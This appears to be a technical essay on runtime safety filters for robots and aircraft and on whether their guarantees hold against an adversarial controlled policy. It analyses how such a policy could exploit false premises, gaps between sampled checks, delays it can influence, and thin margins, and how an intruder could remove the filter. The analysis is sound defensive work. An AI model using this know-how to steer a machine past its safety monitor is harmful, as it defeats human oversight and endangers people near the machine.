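# Which runtime safety guarantees hold when the controlled policy is adversarial

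## Safety filters and what makes a policy adversarial

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes, allows it if the machine can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise changes or replaces it. The controller may be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. Engineers have reinvented the idea many times under different names: run time assurance in aerospace, shielding in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error from rewards), and sandboxing, active safety or emergency braking elsewhere.

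One such filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has flown on F-16 fighter jets since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this incident to introduce *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such filters. They explain that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion, and that neural networks are often too complex for engineers to prove that they meet such a standard. Engineers can instead verify the filter, which is simpler, and they need not repeat the work when someone retrains or replaces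 the controller.

Proofs about safety filters are therefore often stated for any controller. If someone has built or trained the controller to defeat the filter, whether the proofs hold depends on premises that are easy to overlook when the controller is merely error-prone.

### The filter loop

In each pass through the loop, sensors measure the system, meaning the machine and its surroundings, and software estimates the system's state from the measurements. The *task policy*, the controller for the job at hand, uses that estimate to propose an action. A *monitor* evaluates the proposal, and an intervention rule passes, adjusts or replaces it. The actuators (motors, brakes, control surfaces) carry out the result. The system moves, partly in unpredicted ways, and the loop starts again.

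*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) unifies the many filter designs in one scheme, in which the monitor approves an action only if a *fallback policy* could still keep the system safe afterward. The fallback is a trusted controller that usually does something simple, such as braking, hovering, or climbing with wings level. A filter might never hand control to the fallback, but it has to keep that option open.

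Some monitors evaluate a precomputed function of the state, while others simulate the fallback policy forward from the present moment. Some filters switch abruptly to the fallback, while others choose the permitted action closest to the one proposed. The basic filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) measures the room a robot would have left if it started braking now, and blends the policy's command with a braking command when that room falls below a threshold. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses more computation at each step because it searches for a complete backup plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a region already known to be safe. If the search fails, the filter follows the plan it found earlier.

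All of this depends on ordinary engineering. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, computation that finishes on time, and a fallback for when it does not.

### How a state can be unsafe before anything goes wrong

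Consider a drone flying straight at a wall. Its *state*, written $x$, is the list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next: here the distance $p$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it. From one time step to the next the state changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $u_k$ is the action and $d_k$ is the disturbance, a catch-all for whatever the model gets wrong, such as wind, worn motors or sensor noise. No useful proof can allow for every conceivable error, so it fixes a *disturbance set* $D$ and assumes $d_k \in D$ at every step. The *failure set* $F$ contains the states that must never occur, for the drone those with $p \le 0$. Safety means $x_k \notin F$ for all $k$.

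A system can be outside $F$ and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it would have to brake at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time. Suppose the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It then needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so it is safe only while $v^2 \le 10p$. Ten metres from the wall, the limit is 10 metres per second. At 12 metres per second, the drone would need 14.4 metres to stop, so no controller could prevent the crash, but a monitor that checked only for contact would not detect a problem.

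The states that satisfy the inequality form a *safe set*. In general this is a set $\Omega$, outside $F$, in which every state has some action $u$ with $f(x,u,d) \in \Omega$ for every $d \in D$. A controller that always picks such actions gives the set *invariance*:

$$x_0 \in \Omega \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in \Omega \text{ for all } k \ge 0.$$

A system that starts inside an invariant set never leaves it. Invariance makes runtime safety tractable because it reduces a guarantee about all future time to a check on the next step.

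It is easy to find some safe set, since a robot at rest in an empty room can stay safe by doing nothing, but it is hard to find a large one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that outside the largest safe set no fixed policy can avoid failure with certainty, so no filter can allow more freedom than that set does. But Hsu and colleagues put the limit for computing it numerically at about six continuous state variables, fewer than most robots have. Working filters therefore use smaller or approximate sets, and approximation adds another possible source of error.

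The speed limit also depends on the disturbance set $D$. If wind can push the drone towards the wall at up to 1 metre per second squared, only 4 of the 5 units of braking remain in the worst case, and the speed limit at ten metres drops to just under 9 metres per second. If a gust then pushes at 2 metres per second squared, a drone at that limit needs more than 13 metres to stop, so it crashes. The proof is still valid, because it covers only disturbances in $D$ and this gust was outside that set.

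Two further tools appear again and again. A *barrier function* $h$ is non-negative on the safe set, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

with $\alpha$ an increasing function that is zero at zero. Far from the boundary $h$ may drop quickly; at the boundary it may not drop at all. For the drone in still air, take $h = 10p - v^2$ and $\alpha(h) = h$. Ten metres out at 5 metres per second, the filter still lets the drone accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 8 metres per second the drone must brake at 2.75 or more, and at 10 only full braking passes. The task policy feels a gradually tightening rein where a switching filter would slam on the brakes.

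A *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in after a given time. It grows step by step from $R_0 = \{x_0\}$:

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x,u,d) : x \in R_k,\ u \in U,\ d \in D \,\},$$

where $U$ is the set of actions the machine can perform. Filters usually compute the set for the fallback policy alone, which fixes $u$ and leaves only the disturbance free. In the wind described above, a drone that starts full braking ten metres out at 8 metres per second comes to rest between 6.4 and 8 metres further on. The whole range lies short of the wall, so the monitor can accept that state.

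These formulas assume continuous time. *Physical AI* warns that continuous-time guarantees do not automatically extend to sampled or delayed execution. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre in a tenth of a second, so a filter that acts only every tenth of a second needs an extra metre in its margin.

### What a guarantee can promise

Hsu and colleagues describe a safety guarantee as a claim that a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure under stated conditions. They consider it a misreading to complain, as many do, that safety proofs claim to offer absolute safety, which nobody can deliver. Guarantees vary widely in their conditions and strength.

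Under a *worst-case* guarantee, $x_k \notin F$ at every step for every sequence of disturbances in $D$. Control theorists often treat the disturbance as an opponent in a pursuit game that tries to steer the system towards failure. "Adversarial" in this literature therefore often refers to the wind or to another vehicle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a tool for building filters, gives an example in which a learner on a grid must reach a goal while an adversary chases it, and the filter allows no risk of capture. The adversary is part of the environment, and the learner behind the filter gains nothing from being caught. A proof that covers this kind of adversary may provide little assurance when the learner itself is hostile.

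A *probabilistic* promise allows failure with a small probability $\delta$:

$$P(x_k \notin F \text{ for all } k \ge 0) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Wabersich and Zeilinger define safety probabilistically, at a level the designer chooses. The shielding tool offers thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 for a grid where the learner may slip into lava, and a few violations did occur in training, as such thresholds permit. Some guarantees bound the risk over a whole run, while others bound only the risk at each step. If steps are independent, a risk of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand steps. The probability also depends on an assumed or estimated distribution of disturbances. Hsu and colleagues point out that the most serious events are often rare ones, which such an estimate can miss.

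The weakest guarantee is *empirical*, meaning that no violation was seen in tests. Its strength depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble later use. If $n$ independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A bound of 1% therefore takes 300 runs without a failure, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion. Many filters that use a neural network as the monitor have only this kind of evidence. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the same is true of most defences against such attacks, many of which were adopted because they appear to work in practice.

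### Four levels of opposition

How far we can rely on these guarantees depends on who or what proposes the actions. Here, a policy "knows" the filter if the filter's design or behaviour has shaped the policy's choice of actions, either through training or because a person wrote the policy that way. This definition doesn't require the policy to understand anything.

| Level | Knows about the filter | Can influence |
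|---|---|---|
| Indifferent policy | Nothing | Its own proposals, and through them the state |
| Adaptive policy | How the filter responded during training | The same, with proposals tuned to those responses |
| Adversarial policy | The design, including the monitor's model and the fallback policy | The same, with proposals chosen to cause a violation |
| Adversary in control of the computer | The design and the running software | Also any program, data or timing on that computer |

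An unconscious pilot is an indifferent task policy, neither helping nor opposing the filter. Conscious pilots want to avoid hitting the ground, and the requirements for the F-16 system rely on that: the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery and to turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped win pilots' trust. However, the system would not protect against a pilot who wanted to crash, because that pilot could turn it off.

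Adaptive policies arise whenever engineers train with the filter switched on. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies deliberately train and run behind the same filter, and they learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid needless overrides. The same training pressure can also exploit the filter's errors. If the monitor is too lenient in a region where the task reward is higher, training will tend to lead the policy there, even if nobody intends harm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that a learner behind a correct filter stays in the safe set whatever sequence of policies its training produces, but the pressure becomes dangerous where the filter is incorrect.

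An adversarial policy deliberately searches for regions where the safety filter fails. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Most filters have no key, so the equivalent assumption is that the policy knows everything about the filter. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves one state in a million. An indifferent policy may run for years without reaching that state, but an adversarial one may head for it on the first run. Average error rates, which tests usually measure, are therefore of little use for judging safety against an adversarial policy.

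This problem arises in practice wherever strangers supply the controller. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside users run their own code on a swarm of small robots, treats each submission as a black box and uses barrier functions to keep the robots from colliding. Its operators cannot check every program beforehand, but they do not need to know whether a dangerous command comes from a bug or from malice if the filter's proof covers both.

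Up to this point the adversary can only propose actions. Controlling the computer is a separate capability. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) classifies attackers on control systems by what they know of the model, what information they can obtain and what they can disrupt. NIST's taxonomy also separates knowledge from capabilities, and lists control of source code among the latter. An adversarial policy may have complete knowledge and still have to act through the filter. An adversary that controls the computer may be able to falsify or delay the filter's inputs, or remove the filter altogether if it runs on the same machine. A theorem about the filter's output doesn't guarantee safety if that output never reaches the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues also note that adding a filter enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an intruder can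 get in.

### What to ask of a guarantee

Wabersich and Zeilinger criticize much earlier work on safe learning for tying safety to one specific policy, and so potentially to one task. Such a guarantee is a *policy-specific certificate*, and it no longer holds if the policy changes. A *policy-independent guarantee* holds for every task policy, which in principle includes an adversarial one. Hsu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a broad family of filters.

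A guarantee that holds "for every task policy" and "for every disturbance in $D$" may not hold in practice if the policy can influence the disturbance. For example, a drone that flies aggressively drains its battery, and a weak battery may no longer deliver the 5 metres per second squared of braking that the safe set depends on. The filter would then check every action correctly against its model, but the policy's own flying would have made the model false. Assessing any guarantee therefore requires identifying what it quantifies over and which of its premises the policy can affect.

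## The safety filter theorem, which covers every task policy

Hsu and colleagues prove their policy-independent guarantee with a theorem that includes three standard filter designs as special cases. The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is hostile. But it depends on several assumptions about the machine, the sensors and the filter, and a hostile policy can do damage wherever one of these is even slightly false.

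### Definitions and statement

Write $\pi_f$ for the fallback policy, and let $\Omega_f$ be the set of states from which the fallback, left in charge, keeps the system out of the failure set $F$ forever, whatever disturbances from $D$ occur. A *safety monitor* is a function that gives each pair of state and proposed action a number $\Delta(x,u)$ such that

$$\Delta(x,u) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \notin F \ \text{ and } \ f(x,u,d) \in \Omega_f \ \text{ for all } d \in D.$$

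A non-negative number means that the fallback could still keep the system safe after this one action. A monitor may give harmless actions a negative number and reject them, which reduces performance, but it must never approve a dangerous action. Even a monitor that rejects every action therefore satisfies the definition.

An *intervention rule* $\phi(x,u)$ turns the proposed action $u$ into the action that the machine carries out. The fallback, the monitor and the intervention rule together form a *safety filter* if

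$$\Delta(x,\pi_f(x)) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta(x,\phi(x,u)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } u \in U.$$

A state is *certified* if the fallback's action would pass the check there. In a certified state, the executed action also passes, whatever the task policy proposed. The theorem is that a filtered system that starts in a certified state never enters $F$, for every task policy and every sequence of disturbances in $D$.

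Hsu and colleagues state all this for *information states*, which contain everything the machine has learned from its sensors so far. The formulas here assume perfect sensors, which make the information state the same as the state.

### The proof, and a step it leaves out

The proof is by induction over time steps. The system starts in a certified state. Suppose it is in a certified state at step $k$. The executed action passes the check by the definition of a filter. The definition of a monitor then implies that $x_k$ lies outside $F$ and that $x_{k+1}$ lies in $\Omega_f$, whatever the disturbance. If $x_{k+1}$ is also certified, the same argument applies at step $k+1$, and so on.

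That last "if" needs justification. A state is in $\Omega_f$ if the fallback would succeed from it. The state is certified only if the monitor also confirms this, which a conservative monitor may fail to do. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, which builds on the theorem, therefore explicitly assumes that an action that passes the check leads only to certified states. Without this assumption, the system could reach a safe but uncertified state, where the definition of a filter places no requirement on the intervention rule.

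Filters that switch to the fallback whenever a proposal fails the check do not need the extra assumption. Approved actions lead into $\Omega_f$ by the definition of a monitor, and the fallback's actions never lead out of it, so the system stays in $\Omega_f$. The assumption matters for filters that search for the nearest acceptable action, because they may find none.

### What "every task policy" includes

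The proof refers to the proposed action only in the phrase "for all $u$", so the policy's intent makes no difference. The theorem is formally stated for policies that map the current information to an action, but the induction takes one step at a time and would work for any sequence of proposed actions. The policy may therefore remember everything it has seen, choose at random, take instructions by radio, or use its own copy of the filter to simulate the filter's answers in advance. It may also behave well for a year and then change.

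An accomplice who pushes the robot at the worst possible moments, in perfect coordination with its policy, cannot cause a failure as long as every push stays within $D$. The theorem covers this case because each step holds for every action combined with every disturbance in $D$.

A hostile policy can still keep the robot from doing anything useful, even behind a perfect filter. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the theorem to requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "never enter the kitchen, and eventually return to the dock". The paper treats a history as a failure if the requirement can no longer be met afterwards. The filter then keeps the requirement achievable under any task policy. But a policy could put off the return to the dock forever without making it impossible. The final guarantee therefore has an additional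 condition that rules out requirements of this kind.

### Three filters from one theorem

Deriving a guarantee for a particular filter requires only specifying its monitor and fallback and checking that they satisfy the definitions.

The *Hamilton-Jacobi filter*, which takes its name from the equation that describes it in continuous time, computes the largest safe set there is. The method goes back to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who studied games of pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Isaacs showed how to replace the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with the question of how close the pursuer gets. An evader who keeps that distance as large as possible also escapes whenever escape is possible. For safety, the evader is the controller and the pursuer is the disturbance. Let $g(x)$ be a margin that is negative exactly in the failure set, such as the distance to a wall.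 The Isaacs recursion starts at a horizon $H$ and works backwards:

$$V_H(x) = g(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u \in U}\,\min_{d \in D}\, V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The inner minimum selects the most harmful disturbance in response to each action. The maximum selects the action with the best resulting outcome. The outer minimum keeps the smallest margin so far. $V_k(x)$ is therefore the smallest margin the system will have between step $k$ and the horizon if the controller and the disturbance both play optimally.

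For example, a cart rolls towards a wall at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and meets no disturbance. With one-second steps and a start 12 metres from the wall, the value is 12 metres with no lookahead, 4.5 with one step and 2 with two steps. It stays at 2 with more steps because the cart has stopped. From 8 metres, the values are 8, 0.5 and −2. After one step the cart is still half a metre short of the wall, so it takes two steps of lookahead to show that the cart cannot stop in time. With a long enough horizon, the value settles at $V = p - v^2/10$, where $p$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ is the speed. This is the distance left after full braking.

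The filter passes a proposed action if $\min_d V(f(x,u,d)) \ge 0$ and otherwise executes

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\max_{u \in U}\,\min_{d \in D}\, V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

Here the monitor is the quantity that the filter tests, and the fallback is $\pi^*$. The largest safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. These are exactly the states from which $\pi^*$ succeeds, so the theorem guarantees safety from any of them. The game is between the best possible controller and the disturbance, so the computation assumes nothing about the task policy.

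This filter has practical drawbacks. Hsu and colleagues point out that a policy that keeps trying to leave the safe set makes the filter switch rapidly back and forth at the boundary. This switching is safe according to the proof, but repeated hard braking wears out the brakes the proof depends on. When a system has too many state variables for the computation, engineers train neural networks to approximate $V$, and the proof doesn't apply to the approximation.

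The *barrier-function quadratic program* avoids this computation if someone can supply a barrier function $h$. It applies to systems in which the rate of change depends linearly on the action, $\dot x = a(x) + B(x)u$, and it executes the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\phi(x,u_{\text{task}}) = \arg\min_{u \in U}\ \tfrac12 \lVert u - u_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(a(x) + B(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

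A quadratic program is an optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat in every control cycle. For the cart, with $h = 10p - v^2$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, the constraint limits acceleration towards the wall to at most $(h - 10v)/(2v)$. With the drone's earlier limit of 2.5 metres per second squared, the filter leaves a request for 1 unchanged and reduces a request for 4 to 2.5.

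The monitor in this case is the smaller of $h(x)$ and $\dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x))$. The fallback is the action that raises $h$ fastest, which the filter may never compute explicitly. Over a time step of length $T$, an approved action lowers $h$ by at most $\alpha(h)\,T$, so $h$ stays positive as long as $\alpha(h) < h/T$. This argument treats $\dot h$ as constant during the step. The resulting error is important, but Hsu and colleagues say in a footnote that they neglect it.

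The *robust rollout filter* needs neither $V$ nor $h$. It simulates one step of the proposed action and then the fallback, keeping track of every state that the disturbances could produce:

$$R_1 = \{ f(x,u,d) : d \in D \}, \qquad R_{j+1} = \{ f(y,\pi_f(y),d) : y \in R_j,\ d \in D \}.$$

The action passes if the current state and all these sets up to $R_H$ avoid $F$, and if $R_H$ lies inside a small set where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely, for instance at rest. The task policy never takes more than one step between checks. If a check fails, the fallback can take over safely because the last successful check already simulated it from the states the system could now be in.

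Rollouts remain feasible for larger systems, but a poor fallback often fails the simulation, which makes the filter intervene often. With the optimal fallback and the largest safe set, the rollout filter becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi filter.

*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) combines these designs by using rollouts to construct barrier functions while the machine is running. It relies on an earlier result that the worst constraint violation along any policy's future path is a barrier function. Because a simulation must end, the guarantee holds only if the worst moment on the path falls within the simulated time. A fallback that brings the machine to rest quickly enough meets this condition.

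### The premises

The conditions under which a guarantee holds make up the system's *operational design domain*, a term that Hsu and colleagues borrow from the self-driving car industry. The theorem has six such conditions.

1. Every disturbance stays in $D$. This includes the difference between the model and the machine, so brakes weaker than the model assumes count as a disturbance.
2. The state information is right. It need not be complete. One of the filters that Hsu and colleagues derive from the theorem is for a robot in an unmapped building. It approves only actions after which the robot can still stop within space that its sensors have confirmed to be empty. An undiscovered obstacle then does no harm, but a wall that the sensors report as empty space does, and learned perception can make errors of this kind.
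3. Every check uses fresh data and finishes on time. *Physical AI* warns that a shared processor, memory or power supply can disable the policy and its safeguard together, and suggests reserved memory bandwidth or a separate controller.
4. The failure set contains everything that must not happen. In an example from the same survey, a robot obeys all its force and speed limits and carries a cup to a place that an attacker has chosen.
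5. The system starts in a certified state.
6. No action reaches the actuators without passing through the filter, a condition that software agents make especially hard to meet.

A task policy cannot affect the starting state unless someone turns the filter off and on again during operation, in which case every restart must begin from a certified state. It cannot change the failure set, but it can look for harms that the designers forgot to include. It can influence disturbances, estimation errors and delays, because these depend on where the machine is and what it is doing, which the policy controls.

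### A cart with three small errors

Return to the cart, at 10 metres per second with 5 metres per second squared of braking. It needs exactly 10 metres to stop, so the least restrictive filter intervenes at 10 metres and the cart comes to rest touching the wall. If the braking is really $b$ and the cart has a distance $s$ left when it starts to brake, it reaches the wall at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2bs}$$

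whenever the expression under the root is positive.

| Error | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed | Impact speed | Kinetic energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s², not 5 | 10 m | 12.5 m | 4.5 m/s | 20% |
| Distance to the wall overestimated by 1 m | 9 m | 10 m | 3.2 m/s | 10% |
| Braking starts 0.2 s late | 8 m | 10 m | 4.5 m/s | 20% |
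| All three | 7 m | 12.5 m | 6.6 m/s | 44% |

Even with all three errors, the filter removes more than half of the cart's kinetic energy, but this falls far short of the guarantee that the cart never hits the wall. The impact speed grows with the square root of the error, so a sensor that is a hundred times better makes the impact only ten times slower. The cart hits the wall at 3.2 metres per second if the distance estimate is off by a metre, and still at 0.3 metres per second if it is off by a centimetre.

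Now suppose that the task policy always starts braking 15 metres from the wall. With weak brakes, the cart needs 12.5 metres to stop. With the wrong distance, it has 14 metres and needs 10. A slow filter makes no difference because the filter never has to act. The cart stops short of the wall in every case, so after ten thousand runs the log contains no collisions or interventions, even though any one of the three errors could have been present from the beginning. *Physical AI* makes the same point about monitoring in general, stating that small tracking errors do not prove that a model is valid.

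Then someone replaces the policy with one that drives up to the limit, and the cart hits the wall on the first run, even though the filter is the same. The theorem is still true, but one of its premises is false. The premise was also false under the old policy, but that policy never went near the states where this mattered.

The policy can also affect how bad the failure is. The table assumes that the cart holds its speed during the 0.2-second delay. If the policy instead keeps accelerating the cart at 5 metres per second squared, the cart starts to brake at 11 metres per second with 7.9 metres left, and the impact speed rises from 4.5 to 6.5 metres per second.

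In a real warehouse, the errors would also vary with conditions. The floor is wet near the loading door, the position estimate drifts when the cart is far from the landmarks, and the processor responds more slowly when it is busy. An ordinary delivery policy encounters these conditions only as often as its deliveries require, but an adversarial policy can push the cart to the filter's limit wherever the error is largest. A guarantee against an adversarial policy therefore depends on the largest error in any state the cart can reach, which engineers rarely measure.

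*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* includes a test of what happens when a premise is false. In a simulation of small autonomous race cars, the filter's model assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05 between tyres and track. The driving policy had trained only on tracks with gentle left-hand corners but faced sharp corners in both directions. It crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with one, whether the setting was permissive or conservative. The experimenters then lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. The policy crashed in every lap without a filter, in 10 of 60 with the permissive filter, and in none with the conservative filter. On the normal track, the conservative setting had added about one second per lap, raising the time from 30.4 seconds to 31.4.

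The driving policy in this test lacked the skill to drive safely, but it wasn't trying to crash. It reached the dangerous corners because the track led there, and its crash rate reflects this policy and these tracks. A count of 10 crashes in 60 laps, or even zero, therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how often a policy that aims for the weak spots would crash.

The paper's own proposal reintroduces an assumption about the policy. It varies the margin during the lap, giving the policy more freedom where its observations resemble its training data and less where they don't. There were no crashes at either friction level, and lap times on the normal track were as good as the permissive filter's. On the slippery track, however, the benefit depends on the policy being more dangerous in unfamiliar places. A policy with a hidden purpose might be most dangerous on a familiar straight, where this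 scheme leaves the thinnest margin. The thin margin does no harm as long as the filter's premises hold, because every setting is certified.

### Between one check and the next

The theorem covers only the states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ at the moments when the filter runs, and a digital computer cannot run it continuously. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) stresses that discrete-time designs guarantee safety only at those moments, and that violations can occur in between. A drone that travels a metre between checks could hit a thin pole even if every checked state is outside the failure set.

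The barrier condition comes from continuous time. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that the guarantee strictly requires a computer to solve the quadratic program infinitely fast. In practice, the computer solves it once per cycle and holds the result, so the check covers only the first instant of each cycle. The problem is worst in states where the action has no immediate effect on $h$, because the barrier condition then doesn't restrict the action and the filter passes whatever the task policy proposes.

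The cart is in such a state when it stands still 10 centimetres from the wall. There $h = 1$, and because $v = 0$ the condition holds for every acceleration. In continuous time this is harmless, since the condition restricts the acceleration as soon as the cart moves. But if the filter runs only every 0.2 seconds, it can allow full acceleration, and by the next check the cart has reached the wall at 1 metre per second.

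Brunke and colleagues observed the effect on a real machine. They gave a miniature quadrotor a barrier filter that should have kept it from falling to the floor, with a new command every 0.167 seconds. The task policy constantly requested slightly less thrust than hovering requires. The quadrotor left its safe set, and on the way the filter's output jumped rapidly between pushing up and down. A simulated system with a thousand commands per second also left its safe set, so fast sampling alone did not prevent the failure. Neither case involved an adversary, since a constant command was enough to bring the system to states where the filter was inactive.

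They tested three remedies, all of which kept the quadrotor inside the original safe set. One pulls the filter's output towards a trusted backup controller near the problematic states. Another shifts or rotates the safe set so that those states lie where the task policy is known to behave well, so this remedy is no longer independent of the task policy. The last replaces the safe set with a smaller, flat-sided one that contains no such states but excludes a large part of the original set. A follow-up, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), combines several barrier functions to keep the filter from becoming inactive, and derives the longest sampling time for which the system stays safe.

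Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, correct the barrier condition itself. Let $T$ be the time between checks, and let $\eta$ be a bound on how quickly $\dot h$ can fall during that time, over all actions the machine can perform. With the sign convention used here, their tightest condition is

$$\dot h(x_k,u_k) \;\ge\; -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h(x_k) + \frac{T}{2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

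The last term is the new one. To see why it suffices, look at a moment $\tau$ seconds into the cycle, with $0 \le \tau \le T$. The slope $\dot h$ has fallen by at most $\eta\tau$ since the check, so

$$h(\tau) \;\ge\; h(x_k) + \dot h(x_k,u_k)\,\tau - \tfrac12\eta\tau^2 \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\Big)h(x_k) + \tfrac12\eta\,\tau\,(T-\tau).$$

Both terms on the right are non-negative if $h(x_k)$ is, so $h$ stays non-negative throughout the cycle and at the next check. By induction, it stays non-negative in every later cycle. For the cart, $\eta$ is 100 and $T$ is 0.2 seconds, which gives an extra term of 10. The filter then lets a standing cart accelerate only if $h \ge 2$, which means the cart is at least 20 centimetres from the wall. If it accelerates fully from 20 centimetres, it ends the cycle moving at 1 metre per second and 10 centimetres from the wall, exactly the distance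 it needs to stop.

The mathematics behind such a correction strongly affects how much it restricts the system. Breeden and colleagues define the *physical margin* as the amount by which sampling shrinks the usable part of the safe set. They simulated a wheeled robot steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. With ten checks per second, an earlier published correction gave a margin of about $10^{42}$ units, and the robot turned away from its target. Their own condition gave a margin of 0.013 units. This margin also falls with the square of the time between checks, so sampling ten times as often makes it a hundred times smaller. The robot got through a corridor 0.3 units wide with this condition but had to stop with all the others.

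The filter in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) instead evaluates the barrier condition at each check on every state that the machine could reach before the next check under any action. If the sensors are imprecise, it enlarges this set by every possible estimation error. Near the edge of the safe set, there may be no action that passes for all of these states, and the backup controller then takes over.

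They recommend measuring the delay, because a filter that has to work for any delay within a range loses a lot of performance, and a machine's actual delay is usually easy to find out. If the cart's brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command, the filter can base its decision on where the cart will be when the brakes engage. This only works if the delay doesn't change after it is measured. A task policy that runs on the same processor as the filter and can keep it busy has partial control over the delay.

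### What a wider margin costs

A *robust* filter includes the possible errors in its margin. To allow for all three errors in the table, the cart's designers need 12.5 metres for the weak brakes, 1 metre for the position error and 2 metres for the delay, so the filter must intervene at 15.5 metres. That is enough if the cart holds its speed during the delay, but a policy-independent guarantee must also cover a cart that accelerates, which increases the distance to 18.2 metres. At a measured distance of 10 metres, the speed limit drops from 10 metres per second to about 6.8. At a measured distance of a metre or less, the cart may not move forward at all, because it might already be touching the wall. The robust filter therefore makes it impossible for the cart to dock at a loading bay in that wall.

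The barrier condition can absorb a bounded disturbance in a similar way. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) gives the condition for a linear system $\dot x = Ax + Bu + w$, in which the disturbance $w$ can have any direction but a length of at most $\bar d$:

$$\nabla h(x)\,(Ax + Bu) + \alpha(h(x)) \;\ge\; \bar d\,\lVert \nabla h(x) \rVert.$$

The right-hand side is the most that the disturbance can reduce $\dot h$, which happens when it pushes in the direction that decreases $h$ fastest. For the cart, a push towards the wall of up to 1 metre per second squared lowers the ceiling on acceleration by 1 at every speed. At the edge of the old safe set, the cart would then need 6 metres per second squared of braking, but its brakes can provide only 5. So as well as adding the extra term, the designers have to shrink the safe set from $v^2 \le 10p$ to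 $v^2 \le 8p$, as for the drone in the wind, so that an acceptable action exists everywhere inside it.

In a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, the designers enlarge $D$ and the recursion computes the smaller safe set. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) reports that, in simulation, filters with larger disturbance bounds were safer but intervened more strongly, and that collisions still occurred when the disturbance exceeded the assumed bound. The paper's own filter uses a budget for the disturbance over the whole run instead of a limit at each moment, and it guarantees safety against any disturbance within that budget. The filter may then cover an occasional hard gust without treating every moment as if one were blowing.

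A margin can also help the system recover after it leaves the safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) designs the safe set against an artificial disturbance whose size the designer chooses. Choosing a larger disturbance widens the region outside the safe set from which the filter is guaranteed to bring the system back, but it also shrinks the safe set and makes the filter more restrictive in normal operation. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a machine that can survive a brief excursion. In the example of the cart and the wall, it is useful only if the safe set ends well before the wall.

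All these methods need a number for the largest error. Knoedler and colleagues suggest estimating such disturbance bounds from data. When they treated model errors as disturbances on a real quadcopter, the robust filter outperformed the version without disturbances. But the data depend on the policy that controlled the machine while they were recorded. If the cart's records all come from the policy that starts to brake at 15 metres, they contain no emergency stops, no overheated brakes and no readings taken close to the wall. The theorem would still hold for every task policy, but the bound used in it would reflect the errors under only that one.

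## Restarts timed so that a hijacked controller cannot cause damage

An intruder who controls the computer running a safety filter can disable the filter. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, shows how such an intruder can misuse industrial equipment. According to *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), it drove motors built for 807 to 1,210 hertz at 1,410, then 2, then 1,604 hertz, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

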